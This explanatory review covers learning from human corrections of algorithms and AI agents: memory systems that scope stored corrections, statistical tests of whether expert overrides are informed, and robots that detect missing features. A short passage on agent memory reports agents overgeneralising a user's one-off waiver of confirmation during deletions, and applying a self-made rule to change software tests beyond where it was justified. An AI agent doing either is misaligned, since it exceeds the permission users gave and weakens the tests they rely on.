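Several systems store a correction with the conditions under which it applies. *CounterMem* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) does this for tasks whose results a program can check. When an action fails, the system returns to the same starting point, tries up to four small changes to the action, and stores any that improve the result. Each record contains the situation, the failed action, the better action, the results of both, a condition for using the correction, and a running score of how well it has worked since.

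For example, an agent asked for people aged at least 18 may search a database for "age > 18" and miss everyone who is exactly 18. The record replaces ">" with "≥", but only when the request includes the boundary. A later request for people strictly above 18 looks similar, but applying the correction there would wrongly include people who are exactly 18.

The researchers tested the system on new tasks in the same setting, new settings, the same error in a different form, and look-alikes for which the correction is wrong (the third test in the table at the start of this section). On look-alikes, the system solved 49.8% of tasks, compared with 36.4% for ReasoningBank, a system that stores general strategies from past attempts. When it used a stored correction on a look-alike, the result was harmful 11.8% of the time. Removing the condition from the records raised this rate to 34.2%, but raised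 the rate on ordinary tasks only from 4.2% to 6.1%. A company that tested only ordinary tasks could easily conclude that conditions were hardly worth storing.

The look-alike test shows that the system benefits from using its stored conditions, but not that those conditions are correct. The researchers generated each task so that the stored condition did not hold, and kept the task only if a check confirmed this. If a record had the wrong condition, the look-alike would be built around the same mistake.

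In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead present DiscernMem, a system for teams of agents that learns the conditions from experience. It lists situations in which to use each rule and situations in which to avoid it. To test a rule, it repeats a finished task once with only that rule and once with no rules. The difference in score shows whether the rule helped or hurt.

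If the rule hurt, the system first checks whether the task was outside the rule's conditions. If it was, the system adds an exception and leaves the rule itself unchanged. Otherwise, a language model looks for a specific fault in the rule, and the system accepts a repair only if it also works on earlier tasks. If the model finds no fault, the wording does not change. The system adds new situations to the "use" list only after the rule has helped on several different tasks. Across three kinds of agent team, the system's average score was between 0.51 and 4.32 points higher than that of the best alternative.

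This separation matters for the router because, if "avoid River Street when it is flooded" causes a detour on a dry day, rewriting the rule would destroy a good correction. But DiscernMem's conditions can use only information the agent had before acting. If that information doesn't show whether the street is flooded, the system can measure the harm from the unnecessary detour but can't write an exception for dry days.

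Some systems decide earlier, when they choose which corrections to store. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes one that leaves corrections out of lasting memory if they matter only to the current task. That suits a correction about a flood but would be wrong for one about a bridge, which matters to later tasks too, so the system has to judge which kind it has received. *Decision Context* (2026) recommends that memory supply nothing by default, because an agent that applies a rule to the wrong case can do worse than one with no memory.

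### When nobody stated the reason

In *The Memory Trap*, the agent could usually see the limits of what it had learned. The user waived confirmation while the agent was deleting a small file, and the history of the outdated tests showed why they were outdated. When the driver silently rejects River Street, the correction still has a scope, sc(H), but even a perfect transcript doesn't contain it.

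This suggests that unexplained corrections are at least as easy to overgeneralise as stated instructions. The software-test experiment gives some support, since no user told the agent to change tests. The agent wrote its own rule from repairs it had made, then applied it where the reason for those repairs was absent. But the experiments on permission may overstate the risk for unexplained corrections, because a phrase such as "you don't need to keep asking me" sounds like a standing rule, while a single rejection has no wording for an agent to interpret too broadly. Liang and colleagues didn't test rejections without reasons, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

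Work on user edits is closer to this problem. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) presents CIPHER, which compares an agent's draft with the user's edited version and asks a language model what preference would explain the changes. It stores that preference with its context and retrieves it when the agent works on a similar document. In the paper's tests, each preference depended on the document's source, so the agent could learn from its inputs when to apply it. These preferences are more like the unwritten company policy than the flood.

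Guessing the reason from one edit is also unreliable. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the options people choose between usually differ in many ways, so a choice doesn't show which difference mattered. The hill road, for example, is longer than River Street, but it is also wider, has no bridge and avoids the school. An absence of edits can mislead too. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) includes a simulated "weak user" who corrects only some of the faults in each draft, and an agent that treated the uncorrected faults as approved would learn the wrong preferences.

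For an unexplained rejection, the safer choice is a narrow note that records the driver, van, street and date, marks the reason as unknown, and expires soon. The company will notice if the note is too narrow, because the driver will have to repeat the correction, but it may not notice the unnecessary detours caused by a note that is too wide.

Repeated corrections can justify a wider rule, but counting them is not enough. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that turns repeated rejections of overnight options into a general rule, which is sensible if the traveller rejects every one. Drivers would reject River Street about six times in 30 mornings, enough to pass many thresholds, so the router also needs to count the 24 mornings on which they accepted it.

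## Telling informed corrections from mistaken ones

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of when to overrule a formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible sociologist would keep the equation's prediction, even though the equation doesn't account for broken legs. The flood on River Street justifies overruling the model in the same way.

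Meehl still distrusted most exceptions. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the few studies in which clinicians saw a formula's conclusion and could overrule it. The clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula. They saw too many exceptions, and their changes made more conclusions worse than better. The three thought that clinicians who overruled the formula less often might beat it, but nobody had yet studied this properly.

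Counting good and bad exceptions is fair only if they all matter equally. Suppose a nervous driver turns back at every puddle, and so takes the hill on all 20 flooded mornings in 100 and on 40 passable ones. Two in three of these detours are mistakes, yet the average delay is 6 minutes, compared with 12 for always taking River Street. An unnecessary detour adds 10 minutes and a necessary one saves 50, so the detours save time on average as long as fewer than five in six are mistakes. A company that listened only to drivers who were usually right would lose the time this driver's detours save.

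### What a correction adds to the input

An informed correction carries information about the outcome beyond what the input carries. The precise question is therefore whether, among cases with the same X, the expert's action A still helps to predict the outcome Y. If it doesn't, Y and A are independent given X, which statisticians write as

Y ⊥ A | X

Alur and colleagues take this as their null hypothesis, the claim that a statistical test tries to reject. Their test requires no model of how the expert thinks and no particular algorithm for comparison. It works as follows:

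1. Choose L pairs of records whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible, without using any record twice.
2. Add up the expert's errors over all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two judgements and leave the inputs and outcomes where they are. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Calculate τ, the share of the shuffled datasets in which the expert's error is at least as low as in the real one, with ties settled at random. A small τ means that the expert's judgements fit their own cases better than luck would explain.

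On River Street, let Y be whether the street is under water. If the company pairs 100 mornings at random, about 16 pairs will contain one flooded and one dry morning. The driver detoured on the flooded one, so swapping any of these pairs creates two errors. A shuffled log can match the real one only if the coin flips leave all 16 pairs unswapped, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts. For the driver who avoids a former landlord, a swap removes errors as often as it creates them, so τ could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

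The test doesn't ask whether the expert is more accurate than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues show why with an example in which

Y = X + U + ε₁

A = sign(X) + sign(U) + ε₂

The sign function is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. X is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, U lies between −1 and 1, and each noise term has variance 1.

The algorithm predicts X, the best possible prediction without U. Its mean squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from the noise and 0.33 from U. The expert sees both X and U but uses only their signs. Using only the signs adds 0.33 for X and 0.33 for U, and the two noise terms add 1 each, so the expert's error is 2.67. Even with the best rescaling of the expert's figures, the error is 1.92.

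But A still gives some information about the sign of U, which the algorithm cannot get from X. Adding a quarter of A − sign(X) to the algorithm's prediction reduces its error to about 1.21, which is lower than the error of either the algorithm or the expert alone. In simulations with 1,000 records, the test detected the expert's extra information 94% of the time at a 5% threshold. When the researchers matched the records on U as well as X, so that the expert had nothing to add, the test gave a false alarm 3% of the time.

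### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back within 30 days.

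| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted among those who needed it | Sent home among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were right least often, but accuracy is a poor guide here because the rule with the most correct decisions sends home more than a quarter of the patients who need a hospital (last row). Like the nervous driver, the doctors accepted many unnecessary precautions to avoid a few serious mistakes. A threshold of 1 is a fairer comparison, since it misses almost nobody and still sends more people home than the doctors did.

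The doctors nevertheless knew something that the score leaves out. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. In the other 956, a swap changed nothing, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. If the doctors had no extra information, the two counts should have been about equal, and τ was below 0.001.

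No algorithm limited to those nine characteristics could have made the same distinctions. For example, the doctors may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them and the patient's electronic record may not list them, but a doctor can ask. Some of the information the doctors used could still be in a fuller record, so the result shows only that the score lacked it.

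The method's weak point is the pairing. A log with many fields seldom contains two identical records, and if the paired records are only similar, the expert may be responding to a visible difference between them. In a simulation with 500 records and three continuous inputs, pairing every record produced a false alarm every time, although the threshold should have allowed only 5%. Small samples make the test more likely to miss real expertise. In another simulation, where the inputs did not help predict the outcome, the test needed 1,200 records to have an 80% chance of detecting an expert who got about 60% of the pairs right. With 200 records, the expert had to get about 75% right for the same chance.

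The test also applies to a batch of corrections as a whole, so it can't identify any single correction as informed, and a batch that passes may still contain many mistakes. For a particular correction, a robot can at least check whether any reason it knows would explain it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The choice of Y matters. If the company used delivery time as Y instead of the state of the street, the driver who avoids a landlord would pass the test. Each of that driver's detours makes the round 10 minutes longer, so A predicts Y, but only because it causes Y. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they don't deal with judgements that affect the outcome.

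Another drawback of delivery time is that the log shows how long River Street took only on mornings when the driver used it. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) describe this as the *selective labels* problem, in which the outcome appears in the data only if a person made a certain decision. For example, a hospital has a test result only if a doctor ordered the test. A model trained on such data learns what happens in the cases people selected, which may be quite unlike the rest.

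The driver avoids River Street whenever it floods, so all 80 recorded trips along it went smoothly, while each of the 20 detours took 10 minutes longer. Each flood would have added an hour, so the detours saved 1,000 minutes overall. But the log doesn't include the delays the driver avoided, so an analyst who compared the recorded trips would conclude that the detours had wasted 200 minutes. The better the driver is at avoiding floods, the less useful the detours look, because fewer flood delays are recorded.

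The emergency-room study avoids part of this problem. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether a patient needs a procedure. The hospitals can also see whether patients who went home came back, but not whether they went to a different hospital system. Only admitted patients can have a procedure in hospital, so admission may have caused some of the outcomes that made it look like the right decision.

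Jon Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the data on failures to appear cover only the people judges released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others.

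Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. An algorithm can choose 10 more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers can compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80, since everyone in both groups has a recorded outcome. The method can't show whether the algorithm should have released someone the lenient judge jailed.

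Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the case files. The model averages over everything outside the file, as the router's copy of the driver did, so it discards the judges' private information along with their moods. Its decisions were better than the judges'. The researchers inferred that whatever influenced the judges beyond the file was mostly noise.

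The same comparison gives the opposite result for the River Street driver, who averages 2 minutes of delay, while a model that always makes the driver's most common choice averages 12. But the comparison gives only a net result. If a judge based five decisions on something useful learned from the defendants' behaviour in court, but was misled by the behaviour of ten other defendants, the judge would look uninformed.

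Amazon ran into selective labels in 2026 while testing software that assigns warehouse workers to jobs. Business Insider reported that some managers kept overriding it. According to BGR's summary of the report, *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, their reasons were that the software took people away from urgent work and ignored individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. According to an internal document cited in another summary, IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), Amazon couldn't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. An Amazon spokesperson called the report's central premise incorrect. The company said it was testing the software in only a few US warehouses and that managers still made the final decisions.

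The document has a point, because nobody can observe the results of a staffing plan that a manager has replaced. But if Amazon enforced every recommendation, it would never see the results of the managers' plans. It could see both by enforcing the software's plan on a random selection of shifts and letting managers change the plan on the others. This would also require accurate records, and IT之家 reports that some warehouses had edited time records to hide working hours.

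### Blocking corrections at random

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on about 700,000 products at the online fashion retailer Zalando. An algorithm sets a separate discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialise in one type of clothing can replace the algorithm's discount with a deeper one, often because they have noticed a change in fashion that the data don't yet show. The manager's discount then applies in every country.

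In both experiments, the company blocked the managers' changes for a random group of products and allowed them for the rest. The researchers also ranked the changes beforehand, using the company's forecasts of how the profit margin would differ between the human price and the algorithm's price.

| Changes blocked | Length | Effect of blocking on sales | Effect of blocking on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
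| Only changes in the worse-ranked half | 15 days | −65% | +237% |
| All changes | 13 days | −39% | No clear effect |

The figures cover only products whose prices the managers wanted to change. The 237% rise is probably from a small base, since some of these products were selling at a loss at the managers' prices. Two weeks may also be too short to include the later cost of unsold clothes.

The second experiment showed no clear effect overall, but the two halves of the changes had opposite results. Blocking the better-ranked half reduced profit. Blocking the worse-ranked half seemed to increase it, as in the first experiment, but this time the result could have been chance. A company that measured only the average would have concluded that the managers made no difference, even though some were raising profits and others were lowering them.

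It is less clear that the good changes came from hidden knowledge. Zalando's algorithm works within limits, such as a maximum week-to-week price change, that protect against bad forecasts, but managers can exceed them. Huelden and colleagues believe the best changes came when a manager's judgement and the algorithm's forecast both supported a price outside the limits. Some of the profit may therefore have come from being allowed to exceed the limits. A router trained on such corrections should learn to relax the limits, which requires no new input.

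### Packers who change the box

People may also overrule an algorithm because its instructions are hard to follow. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied packers in Alibaba's warehouses. An algorithm told them which box to use and in what order to pack the items, and they departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Overall, these departures made packing slower.

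Sun and colleagues distinguish *information deviations*, in which the worker knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution, from *complexity deviations*, in which the worker can't or won't carry out the instructions exactly. For example, a packer may know that an item won't bend enough to go in the box, or may not want to spend two minutes on a tight fit. For a delivery driver, a complexity deviation might be refusing a route with fourteen turns through a housing estate.

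The researchers built an algorithm that predicted which packages the packers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, packers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of these packages, compared with 29.5% under the original algorithm, and the packages' average packing time fell by 4.5%.

A correction can therefore be worth predicting even if it reflects no knowledge of which box is best. If the packer is going to use a larger box anyway, recommending one at the start saves the time spent on the first attempt, though it presumably wastes some space. The time saved is better evidence of an improvement than the drop in switching alone, because an algorithm can always reduce corrections by matching people's habits.

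### Couriers and the routes they didn't take

The Shanghai couriers tend to choose the nearest next stop, and their overruling seems mostly uninformed. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul trained a model to predict travel times and used it to compute the quickest order for the remaining stops. The couriers' next stop matched the computed one 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two parcels left and below 30% with fourteen or more, so the couriers departed from the computed route most often when planning was hardest.

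The model predicted that half of the routes couriers chose would take at least 54% longer than the computed route, and that only about 6% would be as quick or quicker. A courier who knew about a traffic jam might choose a route that the model rates as slow, but that route should then take less time than the model predicted. Instead, the median route took 51% longer than the prediction for that same route, and the couriers who deviated most from the computed order did no better against their predictions than the others. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul conclude that the couriers didn't have better information about traffic.

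This is good evidence about traffic but weaker evidence about the couriers' overall judgement. The time recorded for a route includes any break of less than two hours. The data also don't show whether a courier went to an office early because nobody would be there later, so that sensible choice would look like a wasted journey. The researchers don't know which route, if any, the couriers' phones suggested. They measured how far couriers depart from an ideal, which isn't quite the same as how well couriers correct a recommendation.

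Selective labels come in here too. The time for the computed route is always a prediction, because nobody drove it.

Experience made little difference to the typical route. The median was 54% longer than the computed route for experienced couriers and 55% longer for new ones. The difference was in the worst routes. By the model's predictions, one in a hundred of the new couriers' routes took more than eight times as long as the computed route, compared with a little over four times for experienced couriers. Filtering corrections by experience would therefore avoid some of the worst routes, but the typical route would still be much longer than the computed one.

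### Why records alone cannot prove expertise

Students tell college advisers things that no database holds. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a programme at Georgia State University in which an algorithm flagged students at risk to advisers, who decided what to do. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as correcting a timetable or recommending careers advice.

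Schechtman and colleagues used a slightly modified version of Alur and colleagues' test. Among students who looked alike to an algorithm, they looked for a link between the help a student received and the student's later grades or enrolment. Five kinds of help passed at the 5% level, although a kind of help with no real link still has a one in twenty chance of passing at that level. On this basis, they estimate that two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly expert. The advisers' written comments support this, since they mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

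For an action to count as *expertly targeted*, Schechtman and colleagues require that it affects the outcome, that the adviser chooses it using context the algorithm lacks, and that its effect depends on that context. They prove that observational data, which record what people chose without any experiment, can't establish that an action is expertly targeted, only that it plausibly is. Passing the test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it.

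A simple example with invented numbers shows why. Advisers send half of a group of similar-looking students to the financial aid office. Of the students they send, 60% graduate, and of the others 80%. This difference is enough to pass the test, and it fits at least three explanations:

| Effect of the visit | Students sent who graduated | The same students without the visit |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 60% | 40% |
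| It did nothing | 60% | 60% |
| It did harm | 60% | 80% |

The college's records would be the same in all three cases, because the last column describes something that never happened. In the second case, the advisers do know which students are in difficulty, but they don't know what would help.

Georgia State ran an experiment on the programme as a whole, assigning students at random to the new advising or the ordinary kind. After six years, the graduation rate was 7% higher with the new advising. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven colleges in the trial where the programme had significant positive effects. This is strong evidence that the programme worked there, but it doesn't show that the advisers chose the right help for each student, because nobody randomised those choices.

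A delivery company could establish the driver's expertise on River Street with two small experiments. Blocking some of the driver's detours at random would show that each one saves 50 minutes. Ordering a few detours on mornings when the driver wanted to go straight on would show that those add 10 minutes. The company would need both results to prove that the driver picks the right mornings, because the first alone could also mean that the hill road is always faster. However, the first experiment would send vans into floodwater, so the company might prefer to pay someone to look at the street each morning and record what they see.

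### When the experts agree

Agreement among experts can look like a safer way to find informed corrections. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a method that uses such agreement for a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls a social worker should investigate. The county's model predicts whether an investigation will end with the authorities removing the child from home. But many children at risk need other help and stay with their families, so the recorded outcome covers only part of what staff are looking for.

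The researchers therefore train the model on the staff's decision when the staff consistently agree, and on the recorded outcome otherwise. Usually only one person handles a call, so the method has to infer the agreement:

1. Train a model to predict the staff's decisions from the recorded data.
2. Select the cases where it gives one decision a probability above, say, 95%.
3. For each case, estimate how the prediction would change if one person's past decisions counted slightly more, and do this for every member of staff.
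4. Drop the case if the prediction depends mainly on one or a few people, because it may reflect their habits instead of a shared view.

De-Arteaga and colleagues report that this made the model significantly more precise on high-risk cases that the recorded outcome misses.

The researchers explain that the method doesn't find broken legs because a model can't predict a decision with near certainty from X when the decision depends on a hidden fact, so the case never enters the agreed set. On River Street, the model can give the direct route a probability of only 80%, well short of 95%, even though all the drivers would make the same choice on the same morning. To find agreement about floods, the company would need two drivers who reached the street on the same day and decided independently.

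The low bridge on Station Road is a much better fit, since every driver rejects that route every day. The log can't show what would happen there because no van ever goes that way, so the drivers' agreement is the only evidence the router has.

Experts can also agree because they share a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with real emergency-room measurements and 20 simulated experts who decided which patients needed priority. The table gives the probability that each model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

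| Simulated experts | Trained on outcomes | Trained on expert decisions | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate, except for one group of patients where they guess | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Half of them turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| All of them turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The method tolerates considerable bias, because a prejudice that only some experts hold, or that experts apply inconsistently, doesn't produce near-certain predictions. If every expert has the same prejudice and always acts on it, the method treats it as knowledge and the model performs much worse than one that ignores the experts.

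De-Arteaga and colleagues say that nobody can rule this out from records of decisions alone. As a warning sign, they suggest comparing how often the model selects people from different groups before and after it learns from the experts. In the last simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, but it also shifted by 10 to 21 points in simulations where the method did no harm overall. A large shift can even be an improvement. They cite a finding that a model using healthcare costs to judge patients' needs underestimated the needs of Black patients in the United States, whose care often cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Better labels would rightly change the balance between the groups in that case.

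A shared habit doesn't have to involve prejudice. If the Shanghai couriers choose the nearest stop consistently enough, a method based on agreement would teach the router to do the same.

Corrections are hardest to check when everyone agrees on them. Suppose the council lowers the road under the bridge on Station Road so that the vans now fit. The drivers will all keep rejecting the route, and the company will discover the change only if it asks the council or sends someone to measure the bridge again.

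## Detecting that a feature is missing and adding it

When a driver rejects River Street for the hill road, the router can check whether any goal it can represent would make the hill road a sensible choice. If none would, the driver probably acted on something the router has no feature for.

### When no known goal explains a correction

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, built this check into a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. In their example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body while it is carrying a cup. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it does have one for its distance from the table. Her push also brings the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learning method would infer that she wants the cup lower.

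Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give a general form of the method that also covers full demonstrations. A goal, θ, is a set of weights on the features the robot has. It assigns a cost C_θ(u) to each thing, u, that the person might do. The robot assumes that people tend to choose what costs little:

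P(u | θ, β) = e^(−βC_θ(u)) / Σᵥ e^(−βC_θ(v))

The sum covers everything the person could have done. The parameter β measures how closely the person follows the goal. At β = 0 the person's choices look random, and at a very high β the person almost always picks the cheapest option. Most methods fix β in advance, but here the robot holds a joint belief b(θ, β), which is a probability for every combination of goal and β. After each correction it applies Bayes' rule:

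b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Suppose the router can represent two goals, the quickest route and the fewest bends, and two values of β, 0 and 2. Each of the four combinations starts at 25%. The driver has three routes to choose from, with these costs in arbitrary units:

| Route | Cost if the goal is the quickest route | Cost if the goal is the fewest bends |
|---|---|---|
| River Street | 0 | 1 |
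| Ring road | 2 | 0 |
| Hill road | 3 | 2 |

The driver takes the hill road. At β = 2, the probability of this choice is e⁻⁶/(1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.0024 for the quickest route and e⁻⁴/(e⁻² + 1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.016 for the fewest bends. At β = 0, it is one third for both goals. Multiplying each figure by 25% and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives the new belief:

| Goal | β = 0 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
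| Quickest route | 48.7% | 0.4% |
| Fewest bends | 48.7% | 2.3% |

The probability of β = 2 has fallen from 50% to 2.7%, which the company can take as a sign that neither goal explains the detour. The two goals are still almost equally probable, at 49% and 51%, so the router has learned very little about what the driver wants. A router with β fixed at 2 would now give the fewest-bends goal a probability of 87%, only because the detour was slightly less improbable under that goal. If the driver had taken the ring road instead, the full method would have raised the probability of the fewest-bends goal to 77% and that of β = 2 to 57%.

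This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it, so the researchers estimate β from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the push, and u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down, so u and u\* will be close. If a sideways push lowers the cup only slightly, a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far. With λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 10, β̂ is 3.5 if a push with ‖u\*‖² = 9 would have been enough, and 0.5 if 3 would have been enough.

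The robot then works out the probability, w, that one of its features explains the push. For this it needs sample pushes whose purpose the researchers already know. It changes its weights by

θ′ = θ − αw(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

where Φ is the total of each feature along a movement and α sets the size of the step. If w is 1, this is the ordinary learning rule, and if w is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push.

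### Tests with people

In the 2020 paper's case studies, 12 people guided the arm through demonstrations. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the correct goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, β was low for every goal because the robot had no feature for that distance.

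Two other cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was the reason. Like the tide, the laptop was a proxy, and a proxy that fits the correction prevents the warning. In the other case, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot could represent. The mathematically best movement drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt. The robot identified the goal only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

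Another 12 people each gave the arm one push. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes the robot could not explain still changed its known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned goals that the people did not have.

The main user study, which first appeared in the 2018 paper, had 12 participants correct how high the arm carried a cup or how upright it held it. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β did not teach it the feature, but it kept the robot from learning the wrong thing from the corrections and brought its movements significantly closer to the intended ones than ordinary learning did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants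 noticed less unwanted learning with β estimation (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task (p = 0.348) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46).

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with a low β might stop and ask for clarification, or might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing it would be a poor choice for the delivery company, because the most valuable corrections in its log are detours around floods, which no known goal explains. Pressing the wrong button by accident also produces a low β, so the company can't tell from a single rejection whether the correction was a mistake or a detour around a flood.

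Several rejections can help show whether drivers are responding to something missing from the model's inputs or pressing the wrong button. Suppose two drivers reach River Street on the same morning and decide independently. If they detour because of floods, both will detour on 20% of mornings. If each presses the wrong button 20% of the time, both will do so on only 4% of mornings. A low β is therefore a good reason to compare corrections from the same day, or to phone the driver.

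### Why the warning weakens in richer models

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a richer set of goals can nearly always find one that fits a single correction. Suppose the router has a third goal, keeping to high ground, with a penalty of 0 for the hill road, 1 for the ring road and 2 for River Street. After the same detour, the probability of β = 2 is 47% instead of 2.7%, and the router assigns a 64% probability to the driver liking high ground. Only more corrections in varied conditions would show that this goal is wrong as well. The method also can't tell whether the robot lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose.

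A large neural network is an extreme case, because it has no short list of goals and can fit individual records. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this in reward models, the networks that learn to score chatbot answers from people's comparisons. They trained the same model, with one billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of the data. Each comparison was in the training set 20 times and left out five times. They then calculated

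memorisation = P(correct answer | comparison in training) − P(correct answer | comparison left out)

After training, the models correctly predicted most of the comparisons they had seen, so a developer who looked for unexplained corrections in the training records would find few, whatever people's reasons had been. Comparisons left out of training are more informative, because the models tended to get them wrong when people had preferred a very brief answer or a refusal. The models had to memorise such cases, but could predict most others without training on them.

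A large gap between the two probabilities shows only that the correction breaks a rule the model has learned. It doesn't prove that a feature is missing, since the length of an answer is visible to the model. In contrast, on comparisons about divisive political topics, where the better answer depends on the reader's views, the models had middling success whether or not they had seen the comparisons. This is closer to what we would expect from a hidden reason, but the researchers describe the pattern as tentative, and five runs that left out each comparison give a rough estimate.

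*Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorised their training data so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass through it. The developers therefore gave the first stage of training only one pass. A company can keep the warning signal by recording how improbable each correction was under the model before training on it, when the model has had no chance to memorise the answer.

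Held-out tests reveal labels that contain nothing to learn. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained for five passes on entirely random labels scored 53.2% and 45.2% on two benchmarks where guessing gives 50%. Models trained with half the labels random still scored 75.7% and 62.9%. A low score therefore shows that something is wrong with many of the labels, but the cause could be noise or a hidden reason.

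Developers sometimes use disagreement between separately trained networks as a warning instead, but it detects a shortage of data rather than a missing feature. After a thousand mornings on River Street, every network will predict a detour with a probability of about 20%, so the networks will agree even though none of them can identify the wet mornings. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that is "irreducible given the current set of features". Disagreement measures only the first kind, and uncertainty about the flood is the second kind.

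Even reducible uncertainty becomes harder to see in large networks. Kirsch trained groups of ten networks to recognise handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, they disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. They disagreed less even on pictures of clothes, which were not in their training data. Splitting one wide network into ten parts recovered much of the disagreement. In distributional preference learning, hidden reasons widen the range of scores, but ordinary noise does too.

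### Teaching the robot a new feature

Once a company knows that a feature is missing, it has three ways to add it. It can compute the feature from input the model already receives, such as the water visible in a dashboard picture. It can record a new variable for every trip, for example by installing a water gauge. Or it can get a measurement for one trip by asking someone at the depot to look at a traffic camera.

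*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) takes the first approach. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for *feature traces*. To teach it to keep away from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person only has to ensure that the missing feature decreases along each trace.

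The robot fits a small neural network, φ, that gives each state (the positions and angles of the arm and objects) a value. It treats every pair of states in a trace as a comparison, with the earlier state, s, having more of the feature than the later one, s′:

P(s has more than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The starts of all the traces should have equal values, and so should the ends. The traces averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs. Just ten such traces therefore provide about 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 among the starts and among the ends. The robot then adds φ to its features and uses the push it originally couldn't explain to work out how much weight φ should have.

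With expert teachers, the method learned most of six features well, including keeping a cup upright and giving people more room in front than at the side. It was least accurate on a feature for not passing between two objects. In three tasks with one missing feature, feature traces gave a more accurate goal than a method that learns the whole goal from demonstrations, at every amount of data tested.

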